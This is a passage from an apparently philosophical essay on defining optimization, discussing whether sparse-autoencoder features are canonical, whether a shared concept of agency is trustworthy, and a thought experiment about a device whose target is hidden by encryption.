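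Researchers often look for the variables themselves with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether such a list is canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of features that don't break down further. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some of them supplied information the smaller one had missed. They also trained autoencoders on the features, and a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can also produce very different lists. A better tool might still find a canonical list, but so far the evidence from networks supports shared similarities much more than shared variables.

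### A shared concept of agency

Agreement among observers on a set of variables would most directly settle whether something is optimizing if one of the variables were "agent". *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from May 2026, gives a reason not to trust such agreement. According to the post, people intuitively think that something wants an outcome if its movements surprise them but the result doesn't. When someone reaches for a coffee, we can't foresee every movement of the hand, but we can foresee the sip. We then treat the unpredictability as part of the person's nature and imagine a free will with no prior causes, although how predictable someone is depends on who is predicting.

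The post adds that this picture is somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture. People may therefore share a concept of agency because they have similar brains and upbringings, much as two networks may agree because they were trained on the same photographs. The post also considers the defence that temperature, too, is useful only to observers who can't track every molecule. It is mainly about how to define AI manipulation of people. Its criticism doesn't apply to Flint's definition, under which a system can reach its target whether or not anyone finds its movements surprising.

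### A target that only the key reveals

A better test of the step from shared variables to a verdict is a device whose target is not expressed in anyone else's variables. The device has a memory of 128 bits and a secret key. Decrypting the memory with the key gives a 64-bit message and 64 bits of padding. Once a second, the device decrypts the memory, changes one 1 in the message to a 0 if any remain, chooses new padding at random, encrypts the result and writes it back. The message is all zeros within 64 seconds, whatever the memory held at the start, and soon returns to all zeros if someone overwrites the memory.

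Encryption matches each possible content with exactly one memory state, so 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ memory states have a message of zero. The target's share of the basin is

2⁶⁴ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁴,

which is worth 64 bits of optimization if every state counts equally. The padding is essential. If all 128 bits were message, only one memory state would decrypt to zero, and anyone could watch the memory return to it. With the padding, an observer who lacks the key sees what looks like a new random string every second.

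If D contains only variables that observers widely share, such as the value of each bit or the number of 1s in the memory, the strict criterion rejects the device because none of these variables settles. This seems to be a mistake. If the manufacturer published the key, other people could use the decrypted message as a variable and the target would be obvious to them, but the device would work exactly as before.

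Whether the device passes under the shared description, which lists every bit, depends on what may count as a target. If any set of states may, the device passes, because its target is a definite set of 128-bit strings. But so does a machine that keeps scrambling its memory by a fixed rule that sometimes sends two states to one. With a typical rule of this kind, only about 2⁶⁴ of the 2¹²⁸ states can keep recurring, so in the very long run the machine would score almost as highly as the device, though it is hard to see what it would be aiming at. We could exclude the machine by requiring that a description's own variables express the target simply, but then the device fails again.

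A variable can be a natural latent in the mathematical sense even if no real observer will ever find it, and the device's key is an example. Suppose that someone knows how the device works but not its key, and records the memory for four seconds after the message has reached zero. A wrong key would produce four zero messages with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so almost certainly just one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys fits. Recordings from Monday and Thursday would each identify the key, and they are independent once the key is known, because the padding is always new. The key is therefore a natural latent between the two recordings, and anyone who has it can calculate the message. But trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The mathematics of natural latents ignores how much computation is needed, and Demski notes that condensation does too.

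Harwood suggests trying to prove that no system can achieve a goal better than chance unless natural abstractions can express the goal. If "natural" means what observers share in practice, the device is a counterexample, since random writing would produce a zero message only once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. Wentworth's argument for convergence applies better to means than to ends. The device needs electricity and fails if it overheats, so a more capable version would benefit from tracking voltage and temperature, but its target could still be the message.

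### Letting the device supply a variable

Adding the device's own variables to D does not help under the strict criterion, because the device would pass when we describe it by its message but still fail when we describe it by its number of 1s. Adding them helps only if one good description is enough, as in the existential test, or if the criterion is covariant and the key provides the rule for translating between descriptions.

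It also reintroduces circularity if "uses" means "uses to reach its target". We can avoid this by saying that a system uses a variable if one of its parts holds the variable and changing that part alone changes what the system does next. For example, suppose the device has a register, a small component that holds the decrypted message. If we put three 1s into the register when the message is zero, and leave the memory alone, the device will write back an encrypted message with two 1s.

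This definition doesn't mention targets, so it doesn't settle whether a system is optimizing. A computer that decrypts the same memory and shows the message on a screen also uses the message, but it doesn't steer the memory toward any target. The definition also excludes the labels under which a rock with a clock and a dial approaches 20 degrees, because no part of the rock holds those labels. It depends on where someone draws the system's boundary, since the register counts only if it is inside.

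A different design shows that the definition is too narrow. *Homomorphic encryption* allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A device that worked this way could steer its memory just as reliably, but none of its parts would hold the message. To count it as an optimizer, we would have to accept that a system can use a variable that no part of it holds, and we would then need another reason to exclude the labels on the rock.
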